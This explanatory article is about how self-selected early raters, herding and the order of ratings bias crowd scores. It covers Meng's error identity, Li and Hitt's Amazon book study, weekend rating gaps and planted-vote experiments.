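# Self-selected early raters and the effect of rating order on crowd judgments

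## How the choice and order of raters can change a crowd's verdict

A crowd rating combines many people's separate judgments of one thing into a single score, rank or decision. Online shops publish crowd ratings of products. The social network X uses them in its Community Notes programme to decide which user-written fact-checks to show under posts, and AI companies use them to find out which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The rule that turns the individual ratings into one result is called the aggregator, and the most common one is the plain average. The result should reflect the average judgment of a larger group, called the target population, such as everyone who owns a certain camera.

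Most of the target population never rates anything. Raters decide for themselves whether, what and when to rate (self-selection), so they are not a random sample. Early raters, whose ratings are among the first an item receives, may also differ from people who rate later. The gap between an early score and the target population's average therefore has two parts, one between early raters and eventual raters, and one between eventual raters and everybody else. Waiting usually shrinks the first part but not the second.

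### The steps of a rating

A person who arrives at an item may see earlier ratings before deciding whether to rate it. If they do rate it, the aggregator updates the score with their judgment, and the platform shows the new score to the next person who arrives.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, add a purchase to this sequence and write it down formally. A customer sees the current rating and decides whether to buy. After a purchase the customer's satisfaction is

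u = θ + ζ + Q − p,

where Q is the product's quality (0 for low, 1 for high), p is the price, θ is the part of the customer's taste that they know beforehand (a liking for horror films, for instance) and ζ is the part that they discover only in use. A very satisfied customer leaves a good review, a very dissatisfied one leaves a bad review, and anyone in between stays silent. So people drop out twice on the way to the score: those with a low θ don't buy, and those with a middling u don't write. The usual names for these two losses, which *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) credits to Hu and colleagues, are acquisition bias and underreporting bias.

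A score can move when the only change is in who decides to leave a review. In October 2019, Steam, a large shop for PC games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared reviews on either side of that playing time, before and after the change, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the three-hour mark as just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the mark grew by 6.6 percentage points. Because games don't suddenly improve at three hours, the likeliest explanation is that the prompt brought in players who would otherwise have kept quiet and who were happier than those who write unasked.

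### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Ratings differ partly because of chance circumstances, such as a bad mood, a late parcel or a slip of the finger. If the resulting errors are independent, they tend to cancel out when the ratings are averaged. The typical random error of an average of k ratings is that of a single rating divided by √k, so the average of 100 ratings has a tenth of the random error of one rating. A tendency that all the raters share does not cancel out, because it pushes every rating in the same direction.

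Raters share many biases only in part. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the formula for this case. If the varying part of judges' biases has variance s², and any two judges' biases correlate at c, then the variance of the average over k judges is s² × [c + (1 − c)/k]. As k grows, this variance approaches s² × c. Twelve judges with such similar training that c is 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. Their average therefore looks precise but is nearly as biased as a single opinion. Adding a thousand similar judges would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth a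 smaller number of independent ones.

Self-selected raters tend to share whatever led them to rate. For example, people who review a film on its opening night mostly wanted to see it, and adding more opening-night reviewers does not correct for this.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn at random. Even biased crowds easily pass this weak test. In one sports-betting experiment, the experimenters deliberately made people's predictions more biased. A re-analysis found that the crowd still beat its own members, though it was not particularly accurate. So beating a random rater is poor evidence that a crowd's score is close to the target population's view.

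### Four ways for order to matter

The order of ratings does not affect their plain average if the set of ratings is fixed. For example, ratings of 5, 4 and 1 average 3.33 in any order. A crowd's verdict is order-dependent if it would have been different if the same people had arrived in another order. There are four candidate mechanisms that could produce this dependence.

Rating order can change a verdict most simply when someone acts on the score before everyone has rated. Valve, the company behind Steam, tells developers that it is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40%, according to Chen and colleagues, and the early raters alone can push a score that low. Suppose six out of ten people like a game, and a shop drops any game with under 40% approval after four ratings. All ten ratings would give the game 60%, but if the four people who don't like it rate first, the shop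 drops it at 0%. Even in a random order, the game has about a 12% chance of being dropped, because of the 210 possible groups of four who could rate first, 25 include at most one person who likes it.

Early ratings can also change what later raters report, an effect called social influence, or herding when later raters follow earlier ones. Suppose two people hold opinions of 5 stars and 1 star, and whoever rates second moves halfway towards the displayed score. If the enthusiast goes first, the ratings are 5 and 3, and the average is 4. If the critic goes first, the ratings are 1 and 3, and the average is 2. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, simulated 10,000 raters with a similar rule, keeping the same raters each time but shuffling their order. Opinions were strongly polarised, and raters gave less weight to a displayed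 average that was far from their own view. The score settled at one of two widely separated values, depending on the first few ratings. In a less polarised population, the same rule led to a single value, and the effect of the early ratings faded.

Early ratings can also change a crowd's verdict without changing anyone's mind, because they affect who later sees the item, buys it or rates it. This is called selection feedback. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, all customers report their own experience, so there is no herding, but each review still depends on earlier ones. If the early reviews are bad, only people with a strong prior liking for that sort of product will still buy it, and their reviews will be more favourable than the general public's would have been. Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, found that positive earlier ratings also made people more likely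 to post a rating, while negative ones discouraged them. These effects may push the score in different directions, so it is hard to predict whether a bad start will correct itself.

Finally, the aggregator may take ratings one at a time and give later ones more weight. A score that starts at 3 and moves halfway towards each new rating ends at 2.5 after a 5 and then a 1, but at 3.5 after a 1 and then a 5. Elo-type chess ratings update in this way after each game. Steam's 30-day score, shown beside the lifetime score, is a cruder case, in which a rating counts fully for a month and then not at all. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) cites a finding that 76% of customers read between one and nine reviews before they buy. Customers who read only the newest few can produce a similar effect, because they ignore all earlier reviews.

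### The size of the error

Leaving order aside, how wrong can a self-selected average be? The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, takes a population in which each person has an opinion G, and sets R to 1 for those who rate and 0 for those who don't. The average among raters minus the average among everyone equals the covariance of R and G across the population, divided by f, the share of the population that rated. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R, which is only ever 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Substitution gives

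error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population and ρ is the correlation between rating and opinion. If fans and critics are equally likely to rate, ρ is zero on average; if fans are likelier to, it is positive. The identity is pure algebra and needs no assumption about how people came to rate.

Suppose that 10,000 people out of 1,000,000 rate an item and that ρ is 0.05. Then f is 0.01, (1 − f)/f is 99, and its square root is 9.95. The error is 0.05 × 9.95, or about half a standard deviation. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is also half a standard deviation when n is 4, so the 10,000 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from four randomly chosen people. The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this because it assumes a random sample. For a random sample of 10,000, the standard error would be 0.01σ,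 and the actual error is about fifty times larger.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, and Meng reports that audiences often find such results too extreme to believe. Participation rates make the figure easier to interpret. If half the population likes the item and 1% of the population rates it, a correlation of 0.05 produces 75% approval among raters, with about 1.5% of the fans and 0.5% of the critics rating. That three-to-one imbalance is large but plausible when people choose whether to rate. Even if every rater were a fan, the correlation would only be about 0.1, so 0.05 is about half the maximum possible.

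ρ cannot be calculated from the ratings alone, since everyone in the data rated. Estimating it requires an outside source for the true average, such as an election result. For Trump voters in a large survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005. At that value, the stated preferences of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for 2024 and found −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.003 after allowing for turnout. The state samples had between 85 and 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22. The survey Chooi used had matched its sample to the adult population. Star ratings are not matched in this way, and they have no equivalent of an election result to show how inaccurate they were.

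Adding raters may not reduce the error. If ρ stayed at 0.05 while the number of raters doubled to 20,000, the error would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 standard deviations. But ρ can change as more people rate. If the new raters have the same three-to-one imbalance, approval stays at 75%, ρ rises to about 0.07, and the error does not fall. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes ρ as the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. The identity also applies at every stage of an item's life, and even a small ρ can produce a large error in early scores, because f is then tiny. After the first 100 ratings from a population of a million, the square root is about 100, so a ρ of 0.005 produces an error of half a standard deviation.

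The identity accounts for who rates. It assumes that raters report what they think, so any error from raters who follow the displayed score is additional.

### Whose average?

All three factors depend on which population the ratings are meant to describe, and that choice can't be made statistically. Suppose a camera has a million owners, of whom 10,000 are professional photographers. The professionals all rate it first and give it an average of 4.8 stars, while the other owners would give it 3.5. The 4.8 average is about 1.3 stars too high as an estimate for all owners, but it is exactly right for professionals because all of them have rated (f = 1). Including later ratings from amateurs would make the estimate for professionals less accurate.

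A difference between early and late raters is therefore a bias only when the score has to stand for people who judge differently. Li and Hitt (2008) observe in *Self selection* that truthful reviews by early buyers can mislead readers with other tastes, and that the error can go in either direction. If a fact-check aims for the right answer rather than the average opinion, a few experts could do better than a representative crowd. Even then, picking judges on skill alone would be a mistake. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a less skilled judge who makes different errors from the other members can add more to a group than another skilled judge whose errors are similar to theirs.

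The purpose of the score also matters. In early 2021 a survey by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group and Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May it overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, used Meng's identity to show that such a survey could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. Two of the survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, accepted the overestimate but replied that they had built the survey to follow trends and compare places. A bias that is the same everywhere does not affect a comparison. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did on 27 March. The reply is persuasive on rankings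 but weaker on trends. The error had been only a few points in January, so as it grew, the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

Rankings of products or chatbots are protected in the same way only if every item draws the same sort of rater. Arbuzov points out that when the same judges score every AI model on a leaderboard, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of AI-written Community Notes, meets this condition by limiting its main comparison to people who rated all the notes on a given post. That restriction left 663 of 1,597 posts, and the raters who qualified were typical in leniency and political leaning. Ordinary rankings have no such restriction, so a product in its first week, with only early raters, may be listed next to one that has collected ratings for ten years.

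## Early buyers who differ from later ones

The tastes of early buyers can push a product's first ratings too high or too low. Fans who buy a novelist's new book on publication day will probably like it more than most readers would. Specialists who install new business software on release day may be less forgiving of its faults than ordinary users. Li and Hitt built a model in which early ratings can be off in either direction, and tested it on Amazon book ratings.

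### A model with honest reviewers

In the model, buyers can inspect some features of a product before they pay, such as a book's author or a film's cast. They discover the rest, such as the text or the script, only afterwards. Li and Hitt call this second set of features the product's quality, though people may judge the same quality differently. A buyer's net benefit is

U = x + τq − p,

where x is how well the visible features suit that buyer, q is the quality as that buyer will perceive it, τ is the weight of quality relative to the visible features, and p is the price. Across the population, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q varies around an average of 0.5.

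Each customer knows x and p but has to guess q. Before any reviews exist, everyone makes the same guess, usually a low one because the product is unfamiliar. Afterwards, everyone guesses the average rating. Customers buy if the expected benefit is above zero, and each buyer then posts a rating equal to their own q. Then a new group of customers arrives. Nobody lies, copies or stays silent, so any bias in the ratings comes from who bought.

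What matters most is the correlation between x and q, written r here. If r is positive, people who are drawn to the visible features also tend to perceive higher quality. For a person with a given x, the expected q is approximately

0.5 + r × s × (x − 0.5)/0.289,

where s is the standard deviation of q across the population and 0.289 is that of x.

If r is zero, the first buyers' enthusiasm for the visible features is unrelated to how they rate quality, so their ratings are right on average. If r is positive, the first buyers rate the product too highly. Their ratings attract people with a lower x, who like it less, so the average falls. If r is negative, the first ratings are too low, and the average rises as other kinds of people buy the product.

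Suppose the price is 0.8, τ is 1, the initial guess is 0.2, r is 0.5 and s is 0.2. In the first period, only people with an x above 0.6 buy. Their average x is 0.8, which is 0.3 above the population's, so their average rating is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3/0.289, or 0.604. The next group expects a quality of 0.604, so anyone with an x above 0.196 buys. These buyers are closer to the general public, and their average rating is 0.534. There are twice as many of them, so they pull the running average down to 0.557.

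| Period | Who buys | Share of the group buying | Average new rating | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x above 0.600 | 40% | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| 2 | x above 0.196 | 80% | 0.534 | 0.557 |
| 3 | x above 0.243 | 76% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Long run | x above 0.256 | 74% | 0.544 | 0.544 |

The average stays above the true value of 0.5 because about a quarter of each group, those who would have rated the product lowest, don't buy it. With r at −0.5 and nothing else changed, the average starts at 0.396, rises to 0.416 and settles at 0.437, still below the true value.

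A large bias can also make the average fall too far. With the price still at 0.8, but r at 0.9, s at 0.28 and an initial guess of 0, only the keenest fifth buy at first, and their ratings average 0.85. After seeing that score, everyone in the second group buys, including people whom the product doesn't suit, and the running average drops to 0.56. The least suited people then stay away because of the lower score, and the average climbs back towards 0.59. Li and Hitt call this dip undershooting and treat it as a sign of buying mistakes, since in their model it does not happen if customers allow for the reviewers' tastes.

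### Falling ratings on Amazon

To see which way real ratings move, Li and Hitt collected 136,802 Amazon reviews of 2,651 hardback books published between January 2000 and February 2004. They followed each book until its paperback came out or until July 2004, which avoided the large price change that a paperback brings. After they dropped books with too few reviews to show a trend, 2,203 remained. The curve that fitted these books best was

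average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156T),

where T is the number of weeks since release. A typical book thus starts at 4.31 stars, and its excess over 3.89 halves about every four and a half weeks. By week ten it is at 3.98. The curve describes the running average of all reviews so far, so the new ratings must have fallen faster than this.

Li and Hitt also fitted a curve to each book separately. Ratings fell significantly for 70.8% of the books, rose significantly for 18.2%, and did neither for the remaining 11%. There is good reason to treat these shares with caution. Even a running average of purely random ratings drifts at first and then settles, because each new rating moves it less than the one before.

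If a book's first few reviewers happen to be generous, its ratings will therefore fall afterwards. Such chance falls should outnumber chance rises, because star ratings bunch at the top of the scale. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the mix of star ratings on Amazon. With that mix, the first three ratings have about a 60% chance of averaging above the overall mean. The pooled curve is stronger evidence than the count of books whose ratings fell, because chance falls and rises should largely cancel out over 2,203 books.

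Two further results support the idea that the early reviewers were fans. Ratings were more likely to fall if the author had already published many hardbacks, and so had more fans waiting for the next one. The number of earlier books is only a stand-in for r, however, because Li and Hitt had no direct measure of taste. When they left out each book's first five reviews, the curve hardly changed, so a few reviews planted by the author's friends or publisher can't explain it.

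Undershooting was less common, appearing in 427 of the 1,560 books with falling ratings. It typically occurred between the 6th and 19th weeks, when the average rating was about 0.16 stars below its long-run level. It was more likely for books that divided their readers and for those by authors with many earlier books, as the model implies.

### Whether customers allow for the bias

A biased score does little harm if customers allow for the bias. To test whether they do, Li and Hitt recorded Amazon's sales ranks for 1,290 of the books over 18 weeks in 2004 and converted the ranks into estimated sales. They split each displayed rating into the book's long-run average and a temporary deviation from it. They reasoned that sales would follow only the long-run average if customers corrected for early enthusiasm, but sales also followed the temporary deviation. Sales were 12% higher when the displayed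 rating was temporarily 0.23 stars above the long-run average, about the same effect as a price cut of $4.71 on a book costing $17.24.

The test is demanding because the long-run average includes reviews not yet written when the early customers were deciding. A careful reader in week three might know that new books usually score about a quarter of a star too high, and subtract that. But the reader still couldn't tell whether a particular book's remaining excess was temporary or deserved, and would sensibly give it some weight. So the result is stronger evidence that customers lacked perfect foresight than that they failed to discount early ratings sensibly.

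The size of the response is also puzzling, because a customer who simply read the displayed average would respond equally to its temporary and long-run parts. In the main regression, the coefficient was 0.50 on the temporary part and 0.18 on the long-run part. Perhaps publicity raised sales and brought in enthusiastic reviewers at the same time. When Li and Hitt compared each book only with itself over time, the coefficient on the temporary part fell to 0.24 but remained clearly positive.

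Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017), in *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews*, found that customers try to correct for self-selection by looking at the spread of ratings as well as the mean, but succeed only in part. Their 2007 paper, *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, was more optimistic, concluding that consumers are "smart" and don't rely on the average alone.

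For the books with undershooting, Li and Hitt estimated that early reviews led about 135 people per title, in the first six weeks of sales, to spend money on a book they should not have bought. This estimate is subject to the same doubts as the sales test. Sellers can gain from a positive r. In the model, they do best by charging more when early buyers are fans, but if early buyers are critics, they gain by cutting the price and bringing in a wider range of reviewers.

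*Beyond the Stars* (2026) models a market in which customers have different tastes. It concludes that ratings help when they steer people towards the product that suits them, and do harm when they prompt people to switch or leave for no good reason. In the model, showing customers only the ratings of people with similar tastes raises welfare.

### Other reasons for ratings to fall

Ratings can fall even if early buyers weren't fans. Moe, Netzer and Schweidel list two other possible explanations. Customers may find it harder to pick out the relevant reviews as reviews accumulate, and people may adjust what they post to what others have already posted. The product may also get worse. Dai, Jin, Lee and colleagues allow for changing quality when they combine Yelp's restaurant ratings, since a restaurant can lose its chef. Books are a good test case because a printed hardback stays the same.

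A book's ratings could also fall because Amazon's reviewers as a whole become harsher over time, perhaps as a wider public joins the site. If they became harsher by 0.1 stars a year, every book's later ratings would be lower than its earlier ones, even if the book always attracted the same kind of reader. Li and Hitt's curve measures time from each book's release and doesn't adjust for the calendar date. After adjusting for it, Godes and Silva (2012) found in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion* that ratings instead rose, on average, with the time since a book became available for review.

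A site-wide drift can't fully explain Li and Hitt's curve, which falls 0.21 stars in under five weeks, because a drift that fast would lower ratings across the site by more than two stars a year. But when Godes and Silva controlled for time, book and reviewer, they also found that each rating was lower on average than the one before it. A popular book can collect dozens of reviews in its first month, so this decline from one review to the next could look like a steep decline over time.

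Godes and Silva could separate the effect of a review's order from the effect of time because books gather reviews at different speeds. One book's tenth review may arrive in its first week and another's in its second year. They found some support for explaining the order effect by people's motives for posting, and also by buying mistakes. When earlier reviewers differ widely, readers have more trouble telling whose opinion is relevant, so additional reviews can lead more people to buy something they then dislike.

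This is weaker evidence against the fan explanation than it may seem. Holding the reviewer constant removes the effect of people who are harsh about everything, but Li and Hitt's early buyers need only like this particular book, not be lenient in general. The same person may review a favourite author's novel in its first week and, a year later, a novel by an author they don't know, bought because of its good reviews. That person's early ratings would be higher than their late ones, as Godes and Silva found. Looking at books that divide opinion doesn't help separate the two explanations, because ratings should fall more steeply for those books under either one.

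A book's age and the calendar date advance together, so studying a single book cannot separate their effects. That requires comparing books released at different times, which works only if the books are otherwise alike. A shop could run a cleaner test by choosing at random who may buy a book in its first month. Early buyers would then be no keener than later ones, so any remaining fall in ratings would need another cause.

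Chance variation in the early ratings can also help distinguish self-selection from social influence. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the evidence, sorts rating errors into shifts of the average, extra scatter and correlation between successive ratings, and links the correlation to social influence. Li and Hitt's model can produce a correlation without social influence, but it is negative if r is positive. When early ratings are high by chance, herding would push later ratings up, whereas in the model with positive r the high ratings bring in people whom the product suits less and who rate it lower.

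### Who buys and who reports

In Li and Hitt's model, every buyer posts a rating. In reality, most buyers don't, and those with moderate opinions are the least likely to post one. Hu and colleagues explain that this underreporting bias and acquisition bias together produce a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, a smaller peak at one star and few ratings in between.

The 2007 paper describes both filters with a simple model. People's satisfaction follows a bell curve, only those whose satisfaction exceeds the price buy (acquisition bias), and only buyers below a lower threshold or above an upper one write reviews (underreporting). If satisfaction averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the price is 0.3, the average review would be 0.558 if every buyer wrote one. It rises to 0.585 if buyers between 0.4 and 0.7 stay silent, but drops to 0.443, below the true average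 of 0.5, if buyers between 0.5 and 0.9 stay silent instead. In this model, acquisition bias always raises the average, while underreporting can raise or lower it.

Hu and colleagues examined about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos from 2005. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test found more than one peak in the distribution of ratings for about 90%. They then gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD and asked all of them to rate it, and 60 did. The students' ratings averaged 3.12 and clustered in the middle, with only 3% giving five stars and 7% one star. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54, with almost half of its ratings at five stars and 17% at one star.

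The experiment makes it unlikely that opinions of the CD were naturally split into love and hate. It can't show how much each filter contributed to the gap of 0.42 stars, because the students had chosen neither to buy the CD nor to review it. They may also have differed from Amazon's customers in other ways. Separating the effects of the two filters would require a third group, made up of people who bought the CD themselves and all had to rate it. Hu and colleagues suggest this comparison for future work.

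Researchers can isolate underreporting by studying people who have already bought or used something. Occasional Yelp reviewers are more likely than frequent reviewers to give one or five stars, even to the same restaurants. In experiments, people give less extreme ratings when asked to review the last thing they tried than when they choose what to review. Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, likewise found that asking customers for reviews makes them more representative.

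Not all rating sites show the J shape. In figures that Bayerl and colleagues compiled, one- and five-star ratings make up about 72% of weekday ratings on Amazon but less than 8% on RateBeer, a site for beer enthusiasts, after conversion to a five-star scale. Enthusiasts who log every beer they drink report most of their moderate opinions, though the sites also differ in many other ways.

The two filters also affect ratings differently over time. If the same sorts of buyer always stay silent, underreporting can produce a J-shaped distribution, but it would not by itself make the average fall over time. The average falls only if there is a change in who buys, who reports or what they say. Li and Hitt acknowledge that changing motives for posting could explain part of the decline they attribute to early buyers.

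### Weekend reviewers

The mix of reviewers can change even within a week. Bayerl and colleagues compared weekday and weekend ratings in almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms and found that weekend ratings were 0.04 stars lower on average. They were significantly lower on 26 platforms, significantly higher on five and about the same on two. Managers and employees of review platforms had expected the opposite, since people are generally in a better mood at weekends.

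The same item got lower ratings at weekends than on weekdays on 24 of the 26 platforms, so worse products or service are not the main reason for the gap. On yourXpert, a German site for legal advice, clients were as satisfied with weekend consultations as with weekday ones, but reviews written at weekends still had lower ratings.

German public holidays provided a check because they differ between states. On Reformation Day, a holiday only in the mainly Protestant states, reviews of employers averaged 3.28 stars there and 3.52 in the Catholic states. On All Saints' Day, which is the next day and a holiday only in the Catholic states, reviews averaged 3.50 in the Protestant states and 3.26 in the Catholic ones. A day off therefore seems to lower ratings whatever the date, but it could do so by changing who writes reviews or how the same people feel.

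To tell these apart, Bayerl and colleagues compared each reviewer's weekend reviews with the same person's weekday reviews. On kununu, a German site for rating employers, weekend reviews were 0.26 stars lower in a regression without this comparison, but only 0.06 lower when each reviewer and each employer had their own baseline. Most of the gap thus seems to come from different people writing at weekends, although the second figure rests on far fewer reviews because it excludes people who wrote only once. On most platforms, differences between reviewers were larger and more consistent than changes within the same reviewer. People who reviewed only at weekends gave lower ratings, mentioned friends and family less often and had fewer friends on the platforms.

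For most products the weekend effect, typically about 0.04 stars, is too small to notice. With Amazon's spread of ratings, an average of 10 ratings has a random error of about 0.4 stars, and shrinking that error to 0.04 takes roughly 1,000 ratings. The early excess in Li and Hitt's book data was about ten times the weekend gap. On kununu, however, weekend ratings were 0.33 stars lower in the raw data, so an employer whose first few reviews arrive on a Sunday could start with a noticeably worse score than one first reviewed on a Tuesday.

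## Later raters who follow earlier ratings

If early buyers skew a product's score, it may stay skewed because later raters see it and change the ratings they give. This social influence is hard to measure because a good product gets high ratings early and late even if no one copies. The best evidence comes from experiments that set the first ratings at random, and from cases outside experiments where the first ratings were close to random.

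### Why people follow a score or oppose it

Someone who is unsure about a wine may treat other people's ratings as evidence. This is sensible on questions of fact. If nine equally reliable people have already judged independently, the tenth person's best estimate is the average of all ten judgments, in which their own counts for only one tenth. But if the tenth person reports that average as their rating, it adds little new information, and an eleventh rater who treats all ten ratings as independent partly counts the first nine twice. Following earlier ratings can therefore make a rater's own estimate more accurate but the overall score less accurate. On matters of taste, other people's ratings are weaker evidence because they reflect preferences the rater may not share.

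In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people ignore their own information and copy earlier choices. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) re-analysed an experiment by Goeree and colleagues in which groups of 20 or 40 people guessed in turn which of two urns some coloured balls came from. Each person saw one ball privately and all the earlier guesses. After several identical guesses, a rational player should ignore their own ball and copy, so a few unlucky draws at the start could mislead everyone who followed. But when about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of players guessed wrong. Players gave the earlier guesses less weight than the theory recommends, which helped the group recover.

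People also conform to avoid standing out. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same plainly wrong answer. Participants gave that answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time if one other person had answered correctly. People probably feel less of this pressure when giving anonymous star ratings than when speaking up in a room.

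Some people instead rate against the crowd. Suppose 100 ratings average 4 stars and a new rater thinks the product deserves 3. An honest rating would lower the average by 0.01 stars, but a one-star rating would lower it by 0.03. Anyone who wants to correct the score therefore has a reason to exaggerate. They may also have more reason to rate than someone who agrees with the score.

### How much of an early error survives

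A simple model shows how copying prolongs an early error. Each new rating is a mixture of the current average and the rater's own opinion:

rating = h × current average + (1 − h) × own opinion,

where h is the weight on the crowd. The own opinions are independent and correct on average. If the average of the first k − 1 ratings is off by e, the next rating is expected to be off by h × e, and the new average by

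e × [1 − (1 − h)/k].

The product of these factors from k = 2 to k = n is the share of the first rating's error that remains after n ratings. If h is 0, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/n. If h is 1, every factor is 1 and the error never shrinks. If h is 0.5, the product is 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 and so on, which comes to 0.113 after 100 ratings.

| Weight on the crowd (h) | After 10 ratings | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
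|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 11% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 43% | 27% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the public would give a product 4 stars on average, but the first rater gives it 1. After 100 ratings, the expected average is 3.97 if nobody copies (h = 0), 3.66 if h is 0.5, and still 1 if h is 1. When h is 0.5, it takes about 12,700 ratings to shrink the error as much as 100 independent ratings would.

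Copying also magnifies whatever made the early raters unusual as a group. With h at 0.5, the opinions of the first ten raters make up 32% of the average after 100 ratings, instead of 10%. If those ten were fans who overrated the product by half a star, the score would be 0.16 stars too high, compared with 0.05 without copying. Raters who exaggerate their disagreement with the average have the opposite effect. With h at −0.5, only about 0.06% of the first rater's error remains after 100 ratings.

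Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, studied a more general model in which the strength of copying can vary from one rater to the next and the site can weight some ratings more than others. They proved that the displayed distribution of ratings eventually matches the population's true opinions if two main conditions hold.

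The strength of copying must stay below some fixed limit less than 1, so that every rater adds some independent judgment. The other condition concerns each rating's share of the total weight when it arrives. These shares must shrink slowly enough that they add up to infinity, which lets later raters correct the score, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number, which lets the score settle. A plain average meets this condition because its shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. So does a rule that weights the tenth rating ten times as much as the first. A score that always moves halfway towards the newest rating fails because the newest rating's share stays at one half.

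The theorem also covers fake ratings. A finite number of them doesn't change the score the crowd eventually reaches, but their effect may take a long time to fade, as the table shows. The proof assumes that raters are random draws from the population, so it doesn't show that a crowd of self-selected raters will reach the right score. It also assumes that raters follow the crowd in proportion to the score displayed. If they respond more sharply at some scores than at others, an early error can become permanent even though nobody copies the crowd completely.

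Xie and colleagues estimated the strength of copying on real sites by fitting their model to 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels, each with at least 2,000 ratings. The estimated strength averaged 0.366 on Amazon and 0.416 on TripAdvisor. At those values, about 6% and 8% of the first rating's error would remain after 100 ratings. These estimates may well be too high, because the model treats the population's opinion of each item as fixed. If early buyers are fans and ratings drift down as other people buy, each rating will resemble the recent average even if nobody looks at that average, and the model would count the resemblance as copying.

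### Eight histories of the same songs

An experiment can avoid this problem by starting from the same conditions several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. In two experiments with 14,341 participants in all, visitors chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

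In both experiments, the eight worlds differed from one another more than random groups of independent visitors did, which suggests that early choices had a lasting influence. In all eight worlds, popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the independent visitors. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, than in the first, which arranged them randomly in a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, "but any other result was possible".

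Downloads differ from ratings, though, because a visitor could follow the crowd by trying a popular song first without liking it any more than they otherwise would have. The experiment is strong evidence that the order of arrival can change a crowd's judgment, but weaker evidence that people change their opinions to match the crowd's.

### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, came closer to testing opinions. Over five months, they studied 101,281 new comments on an unnamed news site. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they gave 4,049 randomly chosen comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, comment quality can't explain later differences between the groups.

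The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it if it had a planted up-vote. These comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than untreated comments. Viewers didn't down-vote them any more often, so they didn't seem to be correcting the inflated scores. Planted down-votes attracted further down-votes but also extra up-votes, and the two roughly cancelled out.

People may be more suspicious of criticism, as Aral suggested. Duncan Watts, a co-author of the music study, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if people on the site generally leaned towards praise. They evidently did, because the site's natural mix, which the planted votes roughly matched, was about two up-votes to each down-vote. On such a site, anything that draws attention to a comment tends to raise its score.

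An invented example shows how this could produce the asymmetry. Suppose a comment normally gets 20 up-votes and 10 down-votes, a net score of 10. A planted vote of either kind attracts six more voters, who split two to one as usual, and persuades one voter to switch in its direction. After a planted up-vote, the comment gets 25 up-votes and 11 down-votes, and its score rises to 14. After a planted down-vote, it gets 23 and 13, so its score stays at 10 even though the planted vote swayed opinion as much as the up-vote did. If the site displayed the percentage of up-votes instead, the planted down-vote would lower it from 67% to 64%.

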